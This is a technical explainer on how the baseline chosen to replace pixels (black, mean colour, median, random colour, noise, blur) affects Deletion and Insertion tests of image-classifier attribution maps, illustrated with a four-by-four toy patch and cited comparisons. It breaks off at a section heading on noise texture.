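# Replacement baselines for removing image content in attribution evaluation, and what each one leaves behind

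## How attribution maps are tested by replacing pixels

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "killer whale". An attribution map assigns each pixel or region of the image a number for how much it contributed to one of those scores. For example, a pathologist may want to know which part of a slide produced a neural network's tumour score. Some methods compute these maps from gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel, while others cover parts of the image and record how the score changes.

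An attribution map is usually shown as a heatmap over the photograph, and a heatmap that highlights the animal can look right but be wrong. In a standard example, a classifier separates huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An accurate map would highlight the snow and look wrong to most viewers, who would expect it to highlight the dog. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) make this point about models that label every pixel of a scene, noting that gradient-based maps can pick up features that merely occur together with the class. Researchers call a map faithful when it matches what the model relies on. To test this, they change the pixels that the map ranks highest and check whether the model's score changes.

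### Deletion and Insertion

Deletion and Insertion are the two most common tests of this kind. Deletion starts from the original image and replaces its pixels in steps, from highest attribution to lowest, with values meant to carry no image content. The evaluator records the classifier's score after each step until every pixel has been replaced, then plots the score against the share of pixels replaced. The test result is the area under this curve. A good map makes the score drop early, so a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from an image made only of the replacement values and restores the original pixels in the same order. The score should then rise early, so a larger area is better.

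The rule that supplies the empty values is the baseline. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, write it as a function Π(x, u), which takes an image x and a set of pixels u and returns x with the pixels in u replaced. Let f be the classifier's logit for the tested class, meaning its raw score before conversion to a probability. If the image has n pixels, let uᵢ be the i pixels with the highest attribution and vᵢ all the others. Then:

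Deletion = f(Π(x, u₁)) + f(Π(x, u₂)) + … + f(Π(x, uₙ))

Insertion = f(Π(x, v₁)) + f(Π(x, v₂)) + … + f(Π(x, vₙ))

The last term of Deletion is the score of a pure baseline image. The last term of Insertion is the score of the original image, because vₙ is empty.

A small patch makes the arithmetic concrete. It has four rows and four columns of grey values, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and it holds a single vertical edge:

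```
0.9  0.9  0.1  0.1
0.9  0.9  0.1  0.1
0.9  0.9  0.1  0.1
0.9  0.9  0.1  0.1
```

Suppose the patch is the whole image and a toy classifier subtracts the average of the right half from the average of the left half. The intact patch scores 0.8. One attribution map ranks the eight left pixels first, and a second ranks the eight right pixels first. With a baseline of 0 (black), replacing a left pixel lowers the score by 0.1125, and replacing a right pixel raises it by 0.0125. Deletion, the average score over the sixteen steps, is 0.125 for the first map and 0.625 for the second, so the first map clearly does better. With a baseline of 0.5, the patch's own mean, replacing any pixel lowers the score by 0.05. Both maps then get 0.375, and the test no longer distinguishes them. Picard and colleagues found that the choice of baseline also changes the ranking of real attribution methods on real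 networks.

Published versions of the tests differ in ways that affect comparisons between their scores. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) averages the class probability over the steps instead of summing logits. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) replaces 1% of the pixels per step, or 502 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide, which gives 101 points per curve. For much larger images it uses logarithmic steps, because the relevant evidence may fill less than 0.01% of the image and could all be replaced in the first 1% step. *FRInGe* (2026) rescales each curve, using the model's confidence on the original and fully blurred images as anchors.

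Many gradient methods return three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, but the test needs a single number to rank the pixels. The ranking can therefore differ before any pixel is replaced, depending on how the three are combined. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, add the signed values, whereas *FRInGe* takes the largest absolute value. A pixel that counts strongly against the class ranks near the bottom with the signed sum and possibly near the top with the largest absolute value.

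*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that neither test needs a human to mark the right answer, which is much of their appeal. The scores do need to be compared with something, however. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, Danese and colleagues found that a random map scored 0.152 on Deletion (lower is better) and 0.352 on Insertion (higher is better). A bright spot in the centre of every image, computed without consulting the network, scored 0.576 on Insertion, well above random, but 0.194 on Deletion, worse than random. PartitionSHAP, an actual attribution method, scored 0.066 on Deletion and 0.734 on Insertion. A respectable Insertion score alone is therefore weak evidence that a map describes the model.

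### Why the classifier cannot simply be given a hole

An evaluator cannot remove pixels and leave nothing in their place, because an ordinary classifier needs a number at every position. A colour image 224 pixels on a side is a list of 150,528 numbers, and the network's first layer multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the products. Any number used as a replacement is also a possible pixel value. Zero usually means black, or some other colour if the software first shifts and rescales the image.

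Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, compare removing a model's input with removing a player in cooperative game theory, on which several attribution methods are based. A player can be left out of a coalition, so absence has a definite meaning, but a model's input can't be left out in the same way. In their example, a medical model takes blood sugar as an input, and a value of 0 would represent a fatal level rather than a missing measurement.

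Vision transformers can process an image with parts removed outright, because they cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a token, and can accept a shorter list of tokens. At least one attribution method, TIS, uses this, as Schinagl and colleagues describe. But the smallest removable piece is a whole patch, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, so this approach cannot test a ranking of single pixels. It also doesn't work for convolutional networks, where the evaluator has to choose replacement content. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that a black image, a blurred image, a mean-coloured image and an inpainted image (where software fills in plausible content) each define absence differently.

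### Eleven baselines

Picard and colleagues ran both tests with eleven baselines. To be exhaustive, they included baselines already common in the literature and several that someone might naively pick. The last two work on the image's Fourier transform, which represents a picture as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase). Their "local mean" is the average colour of the whole image under test, not of a neighbourhood, so "image mean" is a clearer name.

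| Baseline | What goes into the removed pixels |
|---|---|
| Zero | The value 0.0 |
| Random colour | One colour, chosen at random |
| Uniform noise | Random values from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 |
| Normal noise | Random values from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Dataset mean | The average colour of the entire dataset |
| Image mean | The average colour of the image under test |
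| Dataset median | The median colour of the entire dataset |
| Permutation | Pixels shuffled at random throughout the image |
| Local permutation | Pixels shuffled within a limited area of the image |
| Magnitude scrambling | The image after a random rearrangement of its Fourier magnitudes, phases unchanged |
| Phase scrambling | The image after a random rearrangement of its Fourier phases, magnitudes unchanged |

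### Two meanings of removing information

People who discuss these rules often ask whether a baseline "removes information", and the phrase covers two separate questions.

One question is whether anything about the original pixels could be inferred, by any method, from the values that replace them. Zeros reveal nothing about the example patch, because a patch with a horizontal edge, or with no edge, would also have become sixteen zeros. Independent noise also reveals nothing, because its values don't depend on the patch. A shuffled patch does reveal something, because it still contains eight values of 0.9 and eight of 0.1. The outline of the replaced region can also reveal something, whatever values fill it.

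The other question is whether the altered image still pushes the model towards some class. Anything in the image that does so is class evidence, even if it did not come from the original photograph. Picard and colleagues showed a ResNet50V2 images containing only a baseline, and for some of these the network assigned high probability to a particular class. Flat colour and noise depict no object, so the evidence must come from how the trained network responds to them. Picard and colleagues argue that a proper baseline image should produce nearly equal logits for all classes, and that partly replaced images should stay familiar to the model. These two requirements can conflict.

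Class evidence in the baseline distorts both curves, because Deletion ends on the pure baseline image and Insertion begins with it. If the model gives that image a high score for the tested class, the Deletion curve ends high regardless of the attribution map.

A baseline can also lower the class score without removing the image content. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, tested blurred copies of the input as baselines. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 reduced the probability of the target class to about zero, while the values of 3 and 5 used in earlier studies could leave it far above zero. But even the heavier blur computes each value from the original pixels around it, so every part of the copy still depends on the photograph. The drop in probability therefore shows that this model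 has stopped responding to the class, but not that the content is gone.

### The starting image of Integrated Gradients

The literature uses the word "baseline" for a second object, which belongs to the making of certain maps and not to their testing. Integrated Gradients, one of the best-known attribution methods, compares the input x with a starting image x′, by convention all black. It moves along the straight line from x′ to x and accumulates the gradient on the way. Pixel i receives

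φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the starting image to 1 at the input. The scores of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), the full difference in the model's output between the two images. The first factor has an awkward effect. Wherever the input matches the starting image it is zero, and the pixel's score is zero too, however much the pixel matters. With a black start, Sturmfels and colleagues show, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit.

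An evaluator who then runs Deletion with black replacements repeats the blind spot. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so the test seems to confirm that the pixel was unimportant, but the map and the test agree because both use black. Kavak and Wachinger deliberately avoid this overlap by filling removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour, since the classical versions of Integrated Gradients start from black.

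Their results also show how much the starting image affects the score when the evaluation baseline stays fixed, here at the mean colour. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.344 on Deletion. Starting instead from a single image of Gaussian noise, clipped to the valid pixel range, lowered the score to 0.167.

### Baselines in current use

In 2016, Samek and colleagues published a test that removes pixels in order of relevance. According to Brunke and colleagues, Samek's group tried noise, constant colours and blurred copies as replacements. In 2018, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced Deletion and Insertion under those names, together with the attribution method RISE. They preferred constant grey for Deletion and blur for Insertion.

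Mean colour remains a common replacement. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026), which explains models that give text answers to questions about images, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the dataset's mean pixel value. Kavak and Wachinger use the mean colour for both tests, and Sakib and colleagues use mean values for their own versions of removal and restoration. *FRInGe* uses blur for both tests, replacing each pixel with the average over a square window about a tenth as wide as the image's shorter side, or 23 pixels for an image 224 pixels wide.

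Some evaluators repeat the test with different replacements. Zhang and colleagues report Deletion with both zeros and blur. They reason that zeros can leave unnatural black patches, that blur preserves the coarse statistics of the image but still alters it, and that agreement between the two is stronger evidence than either result alone. Schinagl and colleagues average each score over replacements with black, the mean grey of ImageNet and a blurred copy of the image. Averaging reduces the influence of any single baseline, but it can also hide that a method does well under one replacement and badly under another, so the separate results in their supplement matter.

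So most of these evaluations in 2026 use black, mean colour or blur as the replacement. The first two are in the table above. The eleven baselines that Picard and colleagues tested do not include blur, so their measurements do not cover one of the field's most common choices.

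## Single-colour baselines: zero, mean, median and random colour

Five of the eleven baselines that Picard and colleagues tested fill the removed pixels with a single colour: zero, the dataset mean, the dataset median, the image mean and random colour. In each case the evaluator sets every removed pixel to the same three values, one per colour channel. This erases the texture, edges and spatial layout inside the region.

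A single-colour fill leaves behind the colour itself, the outline of the region (which can indicate a class whatever the fill) and the surrounding pixels. The surrounding pixels matter most early in Deletion, when the removed pixels are often scattered dots. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that a pixel's neighbours reveal a lot about its original value no matter what replaces it. For example, a grey dot in a blue sky hides very little. A single colour hides content well only where the removed pixels form a solid area.

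### Zero before and after normalisation

"Zero" can refer to two different operations, because most classifiers do not take raw pixel values. Software first scales each channel to the range from 0 to 1, then normalises it by subtracting the channel's average over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. For ImageNet networks, the usual averages for red, green and blue are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and the usual standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A scaled red value p reaches the network as (p − 0.485) / 0.229.

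| Colour | Raw red, green, blue | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | −2.12, −2.04, −1.80 |
| Dataset mean | 0.485, 0.456, 0.406 | 0, 0, 0 |
| White | 1, 1, 1 | 2.25, 2.43, 2.64 |

Setting a region's pixels to zero makes the region black in the raw image, but in the normalised image it gives the region ImageNet's average colour, a slightly warm grey with RGB values of about 124, 116, 104 on a 0–255 scale.

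Both operations appear in the literature. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) fills with zeros after normalisation and therefore lists the baseline as the dataset mean. Brunke and colleagues treat black, mid-grey (127), white and "zero after preprocessing" as four separate baselines, and point out that RISE uses the last of these implicitly. RISE covers random parts of an image by multiplying the preprocessed image by a mask, which sets pixels to zero wherever the mask is zero.

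*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, chose black as the starting image because a black image signifies the absence of objects, both to people and to an object classifier. It added that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. The argument for normalised zero is that the network's first layer multiplies each input by a weight, so an input of zero adds nothing to the sum. But Brunke and colleagues note that an all-zero input still produces activity in a ResNet-50, because its layers also add learned constants called biases.

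The terms "zero" and "black" can also refer to different colours. The Keras version of ResNet50V2 expects values scaled to the range from −1 to 1, so pixels set to zero after scaling are mid-grey. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) distinguishes "zeros" from "black", which it defines as the lowest value in the current input. In a foggy photograph, that value may be a fairly light grey.

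### Finding out which zero a paper used

The released code is the best place to check which colour a zero baseline produces. If the code replaces pixels before normalisation, zero means black. If it replaces them afterwards, zero means the dataset mean, or mid-grey for a network that takes values from −1 to 1. Many implementations don't set a colour explicitly but multiply the image by a mask of ones and zeros, which makes the removed pixels zero in whatever units the image has at that point.

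When a paper's code is unavailable, its example images usually help identify what it means by zero, since black and grey patches are easy to tell apart. Some plotting software rescales normalised images before displaying them, so the untouched parts should also be checked for natural colours. The list of baselines can help as well. On a network with standard normalisation, normalised zero and the dataset mean are the same colour, so they must give the same scores. If a paper reports different scores for zero and the dataset mean, its zero must be another colour. Picard and colleagues test the two separately, which suggests that their zero is black or mid-grey.

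*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist under which authors state choices such as the reference they compare against. For images, a reference of "zero" meets that standard only if the authors also state the units.

### The blind spot of every constant colour

A black baseline doesn't remove a black object, as the previous section showed, and any other constant similarly fails to remove content close to its own colour. Replacing a pixel of value p with a constant c changes it by c − p, which is almost nothing when p is close to c. Gevaert and colleagues raise this concern about the mean, noting that a pixel near the average colour may keep its information. For example, a Deletion test that uses the mean colour can leave a grey road almost unchanged.

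The four-by-four patch, with values of 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, shows the effect. The toy classifier again scores left minus right, and one attribution map ranks the left pixels first, the other the right pixels. The table adds a fourth colour, 0.9, for comparison.

| Colour c | Score change per left pixel replaced | Score change per right pixel replaced | Each row after replacing the right half | Deletion, left-first map | Deletion, right-first map |
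|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1125 | +0.0125 | 0.9 0.9 0 0 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9 0.9 0.1 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.575 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.9 0.9 0.5 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 0.9 0.9 0.9 | 0.575 | 0.175 |

With c = 0.1, replacing the half of the image that already has that value changes nothing, so the edge remains. The two Deletion scores differ by 0.5 − c, so the left-first map scores better for dark colours (c below 0.5), the maps tie at 0.5, and the right-first map scores better for light colours. It is hard to call any of these results wrong, because the classifier compares the two halves, and how much each half contributes depends on what counts as an empty half.

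The problem is worse when the chosen colour is meaningful in the images. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black starting image for Integrated Gradients on skin-cancer photographs. Black is strongly associated with melanoma, so the dark lesion would receive almost no attribution. A Deletion test with black would have the same weakness, since it would barely change the darkest parts of the lesion.

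Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied models that mark flooded areas in satellite radar images. They warn that replacement values in radar data can carry physical meaning. One replacement they use is the lowest value in each channel. Calm water looks dark because it reflects radar pulses away from the satellite, so a region filled with the minimum may look like water, which the model is trying to detect. They also fill regions with the average of a class. When that class is the background, the fill is roughly average dry land. The two replacements therefore represent "no content" differently, and the relevance maps changed with such choices, sometimes so much that they contradicted each other.

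One way to avoid the blind spot is to move every pixel as far as possible from its original value instead of using a single colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* calls this the maximum distance baseline and describes it for Integrated Gradients. On the example patch, it turns 0.9 into 0 and 0.1 into 1, so every row becomes 0 0 1 1. All the pixels change, but the result is a high-contrast negative with the edge in the same place. The article rejects this baseline as a way to represent missing information because so much of the original remains readable.

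### Dataset mean and dataset median

The dataset mean is the average of each colour channel over every pixel of every training image. The median is the middle value of each channel over the same pixels, so a minority of very bright or dark pixels affects it less.

Unlike the mean colour, a mean image can contain a blurry outline when most pictures share a layout, as centred faces do, because it averages the dataset separately at each position. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried both as starting images for Integrated Gradients. The difference was small because the dataset shows objects on a grey background, so both baselines came out grey.

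Mean and median colours do not depend on the image under test, so the values written into a region contain no information about what was there, and every Deletion curve on a given network ends on the same flat image. Any difference in results between the two colours must come from how the network responds to each colour and to its contrast with the remaining pixels.

That response can be large. Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, trained small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. They then replaced all but the two highest-ranked of the 784 pixels in each image. Accuracy was 99.5% when they used the dataset mean as the replacement, but 78.7% when they used the lowest value in each image.

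The lowest value in an MNIST image is the black of the background. Most pixels are background, so black is also the dataset median, while the mean is a dark grey of about 0.13. The experiment therefore in effect compares the mean with the median, although it was not described that way. Neither colour carries any information about the digit, yet accuracy differed by 21 percentage points. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, where pixel values are less skewed and the mean and median should be closer together.

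### The mean of the image under test

Filling with the image mean destroys the same texture, edges and positions as filling with the other colours, but it keeps the original's average red, green and blue values. A bird among leaves gets a greenish fill and a whale at sea gets a bluish one. These averages are not enough to describe the object, but they can be a clue to its habitat, and a classifier that uses background colour may respond to them.

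The fill colour can therefore carry class evidence itself. If a network partly recognises whales by the blue around them, replacing the sea with the image's mean colour preserves some of that evidence. The flat image at the end of Deletion also differs from one photograph to the next, so the final score can vary for reasons unrelated to the attribution map.

The main advantage of the image mean is that it blends in better than black. But like any constant colour, it barely changes regions that are already close to that colour, and which regions those are depends on the image. In a photograph that is mostly sky, the mean is close to the colour of the sky, so replacing sky with it changes little. The sky would then seem unimportant even to a model that relies on it.

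### Random colour

A randomly drawn colour fails to hide objects of a similar colour, but which objects those are changes with each draw. If the evaluator draws each channel uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of landing within 0.1 of a given mid-range colour in all three channels is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Random colours therefore don't consistently miss objects of any one colour, whereas a black baseline always misses black objects.

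Averaging over many draws may bring the blind spot back. The toy classifier only adds and subtracts pixel values, so its average score over all random greys equals its score with the average grey, 0.5. Both maps then get 0.375 again. The same happens with a black-and-white pair, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists among the alternatives for Integrated Gradients. On the patch, a black start gives each left pixel 0.1125 and each right pixel −0.0125. A white start swaps those numbers, so the average is 0.05 for every pixel, the same as with a grey start. A real network is not linear, so averaging over colours may avoid the blind spot, but it is not guaranteed to.

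The number of draws needed depends on how much the score varies with the colour. If the standard deviation across draws is s, the average of m draws has a standard error of s/√m, so reaching a standard error of e takes about (s/e)² draws. For the left-first map, the Deletion score is 0.125 + 0.5c. With c drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a single draw can give any score from 0.125 to 0.625, and the standard deviation is 0.144. Reaching a standard error of 0.02 then takes 53 draws, and 0.01 takes 209.

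These figures apply to one image. If an evaluator draws a new colour for each of 1,000 images, averaging over the images also averages out much of the variation due to colour. With the same spread, the colours would add a standard error of only about 0.005 to the dataset average. Using one colour for the whole dataset loses this benefit because every image shares the same draw. A sensible way to choose m is to try about 20 colours on a few images, estimate s, and calculate m from s.

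Brunke and colleagues object to random baselines because they change between runs, which makes results harder to reproduce. Saving the random seed and using the same colours for every attribution method largely answers this objection. The units also matter. If the evaluator draws values between 0 and 1 after normalisation, the raw red value only ranges from 0.485 to 0.714, and the "random" colours are all moderately light.

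### What comparisons between colours have found

The comparisons below show how much the choice of colour can matter. They used networks designed well before 2025, so an evaluator cannot use them to choose a colour for a current model.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tested several starting images for Integrated Gradients on Inception V4, using 1,000 correctly classified photographs. It removed the top-ranked pixels by replacing them with the mean or by blurring them. Training images and uniform noise beat most of the other starting images. The blurred starting image also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring. This may be more because the map and the test both used blurring than because the map was better.

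Another version of the test replaced a whole box around the map's centre of mass. All the starting images scored about the same, and only slightly better than a random map, perhaps because most objects sit near the middle of the photograph. The article does not name a best baseline.

Gevaert and colleagues compared mean colour, blur and uniform noise as replacements in the Deletion and Insertion tests. They used a ResNet18 and 256 ImageNet photographs, and replaced at most 15% of the pixels. Deletion scores with the mean colour had a rank correlation of 0.87 with those from blur and 0.85 with those from noise. For Insertion, the correlations were 0.89 with blur and only 0.54 with noise. They concluded that different replacements mostly give redundant information, and advised choosing one that suits the data instead of running them all.

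That conclusion is weaker than it looks. They computed the correlations from the scores of individual images and then averaged over attribution methods, so a high correlation means that images that score high under one replacement also tend to score high under another. This could easily happen because the network is more confident about some photographs, even if the attribution methods change order. They also replaced at most 15% of the pixels, which leaves out the later part of the curve, where the fill colour covers most of the image. Their finding is therefore compatible with the large ranking changes that Picard and colleagues observed.

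More recently, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared black and mean colour directly by varying the starting image for three related methods, using a ResNet18 and 500 ImageNet photographs. The score is DiffID, the Insertion score minus the Deletion score, so higher is better.

| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 |
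| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 |

Zero was the worst start for ordinary Integrated Gradients and the best for the spectral version, which the paper introduces, so there is no general ordering of the colours here. The spectral method scores more than twice as high as ordinary Integrated Gradients with a zero start, but the two are nearly equal with a blurred start. Most of the spectral method's apparent advantage therefore depends on the starting image.

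### A baseline on the decision boundary

Because no colour consistently works best, some researchers prefer to derive the baseline from the model. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that a neutral input must lie on the model's decision boundary. For a two-class model, this is the set of inputs to which the model assigns a probability of one half for each class. Their proposal concerns the starting image of Integrated Gradients, but the same idea of neutrality could apply to replacement values.

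They also require the baseline to lie within the range of the training data, since the model's behaviour elsewhere is unreliable, and to be the boundary point closest to the input. A straight line from a distant point may cross the boundary several times, which mixes the gradients from each crossing in the final scores. They argue that if the path starts from the closest point, every feature that matters should get a positive score.

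Their search algorithm starts from an example and checks which class the model predicts. It picks a random training example of the other class and moves towards it, taking larger steps the further the probability is from one half. It repeats this until the two classes are equally likely. The search produces a collection of boundary points, and the user takes the one nearest to the input. An optional setting shrinks the steps over time to prevent endless loops, but if they shrink too fast, the search can stall before it reaches the boundary.

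Morasso and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two or three features and on 2,500 simulated brain images, in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information about the class. The points they found generally agreed with two existing tools for drawing boundaries. Integrated Gradients gave only positive scores from the nearest boundary point, but both positive and negative scores from a poorly chosen one. Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that using synthetic data and a single attribution method limits their conclusions. The algorithm also handles only two classes, and with a thousand classes, a point where two of them tie at one half each is far from neutral.

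For the toy classifier, neutrality alone also does not determine which colour to use. If a positive score means "brighter on the left" and a negative one means "brighter on the right", every flat image scores zero, so black, white and all the greys lie on the boundary. The boundary point closest to the example patch is a flat grey of 0.5. As Morasso and colleagues would predict, it gives every pixel a positive score, but every pixel gets the same score, 0.05. This grey is again the one replacement colour that cannot separate the two maps.

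A more basic objection for photographs is that a tiny, carefully chosen change is often enough to push an image across a network's decision boundary. The nearest boundary point may therefore look just like the original, and filling a region from it would remove almost nothing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) raised a related concern that a baseline image with a near-zero score could be an adversarial one, built to fool the network, and that its artefacts would then show up in the attribution map. The paper therefore also required a complete absence of signal. Lying on the boundary gives an image a neutral score but doesn't make it free of signal, which is what removing image content requires.

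### When replacing pixels improves the prediction

Subramanian and colleagues found that a classifier can do better when some of its input pixels are replaced with the dataset mean. They ranked pixels by the gradient of the loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is) and replaced the lowest-ranked ones. On all ten MNIST digits, their network's accuracy was 99.03% on intact images and 99.6% after they replaced the lowest-ranked 10% of pixels. Replacing a random 10% lowered accuracy from the intact level to 98.4%.

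Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value before ranking strengthened the effect. With 70% of the pixels removed, accuracy was still 99.3%, compared with 42.7% for random removal. A network that detects singing in audio recordings showed a similar improvement at some levels of removal.

The ranking behind this gain used information that the classifier does not have, because computing the loss requires the correct answer. The gain disappeared when the ranking used the gradient's absolute size instead of its signed value. The networks were also small, the tasks were simple, and the result is now several years old.

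The signs suggest an explanation. In this ranking, the lowest-ranked pixels are those where a higher value would increase the loss, so darkening them should reduce it. The MNIST mean is dark, so filling bright pixels with it pushes the image towards the correct answer, even though the fill is meant to remove information. Subramanian and colleagues found that the pattern reversed when they used the brightest value in the image instead, which fits this account. They put more weight on whether the edges of the digit survive, and both factors may contribute.

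Replacing the highest-ranked 30% of pixels instead lowered accuracy to 43.5% when pixels were ranked by the plain gradient, and to 22.0% when they were ranked by the gradient multiplied by the input. With only the digits zero and one, random guessing is right about half the time, so a network that had merely lost its evidence should have fallen to about 50%. The fill must have been supplying evidence for the wrong digit.

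A score that rises after a replacement therefore doesn't always mean that the replaced region had a misleading or distracting influence on the model, which is the usual interpretation and the one Schlegel and Hänsch follow. In the example patch, replacing the dark right half with black raises the score from 0.8 to 0.9 because the classifier relies on that half being dark, and black is darker than the original pixels.

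## Noise baselines: uniform and Gaussian

A noise baseline gives each removed pixel its own random value, so the filled region looks like television static. Picard and colleagues tested uniform noise between 0 and 1 and Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

Uniform noise replaces each pixel with its own random colour, so only a few scattered pixels end up close to their original colour. A fill with one random colour, by contrast, can leave a whole object almost unchanged if that colour happens to be close to the object's.

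### Replacing a pixel and adding noise to it

"Noise" can refer to two operations. Replacement overwrites the original value x with a random value ξ, which leaves no information about x. Addition writes x + ξ, which leaves a noisy copy of the image.

The random part of that copy largely cancels out when averaged over an area. Uniform noise on [0,1] has a standard deviation of 0.289, so its average over a block of 16 by 16 pixels has a standard deviation of 0.289/16, or 0.018. Adding the noise therefore raises the block's average brightness by 0.5, give or take 0.018, and anything as large as the block remains in the image, only brighter.

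The four-by-four patch, with 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, shows the difference. Both versions below use the same sixteen random values.

```
Replaced                   Added
0.37  0.95  0.73  0.60     1.27  1.85  0.83  0.70
0.16  0.16  0.06  0.87     1.06  1.06  0.16  0.97
0.60  0.71  0.02  0.97     1.50  1.61  0.12  1.07
0.83  0.21  0.18  0.18     1.73  1.11  0.28  0.28
```

The toy classifier, which subtracts the right half's average from the left half's, gave the intact patch a score of 0.8. The score is 0.05 when noise replaces the pixels and 0.85 when noise is added to them. Many of the sums exceed 1, so software may clip them to 1. Clipping lowers the score to 0.46, but the edge is still easy to see.

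Theory also suggests that added noise is a weak way to remove content. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) analysed linear classifiers with random weights. The random noise needed to change a prediction was about √d times the distance to the decision boundary, where d is the number of inputs. For a 224×224 colour image, √d is 388, so random noise must be hundreds of times larger than the smallest change that would flip the prediction. Adding a little noise can serve other purposes, such as roughening interpolated pixels, but it doesn't remove content by itself.

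The literature does not always distinguish adding noise to a pixel from replacing the pixel with noise. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses the phrase "adding noise" for a formula by Fong and Vedaldi, m·x + (1 − m)·η, where x is the original pixel value, m is a mask value between 0 and 1, and η is Gaussian noise. Noise replaces the pixel completely when m = 0, but half of the original value remains when m = 0.5.

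Picard and colleagues describe replacing pixels in their list of baselines, but their proposition about uniform noise defines the altered pixel as x + ξ, which adds noise to the original value. Their measurements therefore probably use replacement, while their theory covers addition. According to the proposition, ranking pixels by their weights gives the lowest Deletion score for a linear model. They conclude from this that noise favours plain gradient maps.

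The toy classifier contradicts the proposition. Its weights are positive on the left and negative on the right, so according to the proposition the left pixels should come first. But the added noise averages 0.5, which raises the score by an average of 0.0625 for each left pixel. Deletion, where lower is better, then averages 1.05 for the left-first map and 0.55 for the right-first map. When the noise replaces the pixels instead, the two maps tie at 0.375.

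### The valid range and clipping

Uniform noise on [0,1] stays within the range of possible pixel values. With standard normal noise, 66% of values fall outside that range, half of all values being below 0 and 16% above 1. A network can still process these out-of-range values, but no photograph contains them.

The two common ways to bring the values back into range produce different images. Clipping moves each stray value to the nearest limit, so half of all values become exactly 0 and 16% become exactly 1. In a colour image, one pixel in eight turns pure black. Truncation redraws stray values until they fall within range, which gives nearly uniform noise.

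*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses a truncated Gaussian baseline for Integrated Gradients. It centres the noise on the original photograph, which adds noise to the content instead of replacing it, so the photograph stays recognisable when the standard deviation is small. The article notes that the result approaches uniform noise as the standard deviation grows. This is true of truncation, but clipping would push nearly every value to 0 or 1.

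A third option is to centre the noise before clipping. The Python library `detectors` creates its Gaussian noise images by drawing standard normal values, adding 0.5 and clipping to [0,1]. About 31% of the values then become 0 and about 31% become 1.

These choices change the average brightness of the fill. Because the toy classifier is linear, its average Deletion score depends only on that brightness:

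| Noise | Mean | Standard deviation | Average Deletion, left-first map | Average Deletion, right-first map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0,1] | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard normal, unclipped | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Standard normal, clipped | 0.316 | 0.398 | 0.283 | 0.467 |
| Standard normal, truncated | 0.460 | 0.282 | 0.355 | 0.395 |
| Standard normal plus 0.5, clipped | 0.5 | 0.430 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

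Unclipped normal noise therefore acts like black on average, and uniform noise acts like mid-grey. If an evaluator reports only "Gaussian noise", the baselines that fit this description can differ as much as two solid colours do.

The units matter as much for noise as they do for zero. If the evaluator writes standard normal noise after the usual ImageNet normalisation, the fill is centred on the dataset's mean colour, and 96% to 97% of its values are valid pixel values. Uniform noise written at that stage has the same narrow range as random colours, with a standard deviation of 0.066 in the raw red channel. It looks like faint grain on light grey instead of strong static.

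### The texture that noise puts in

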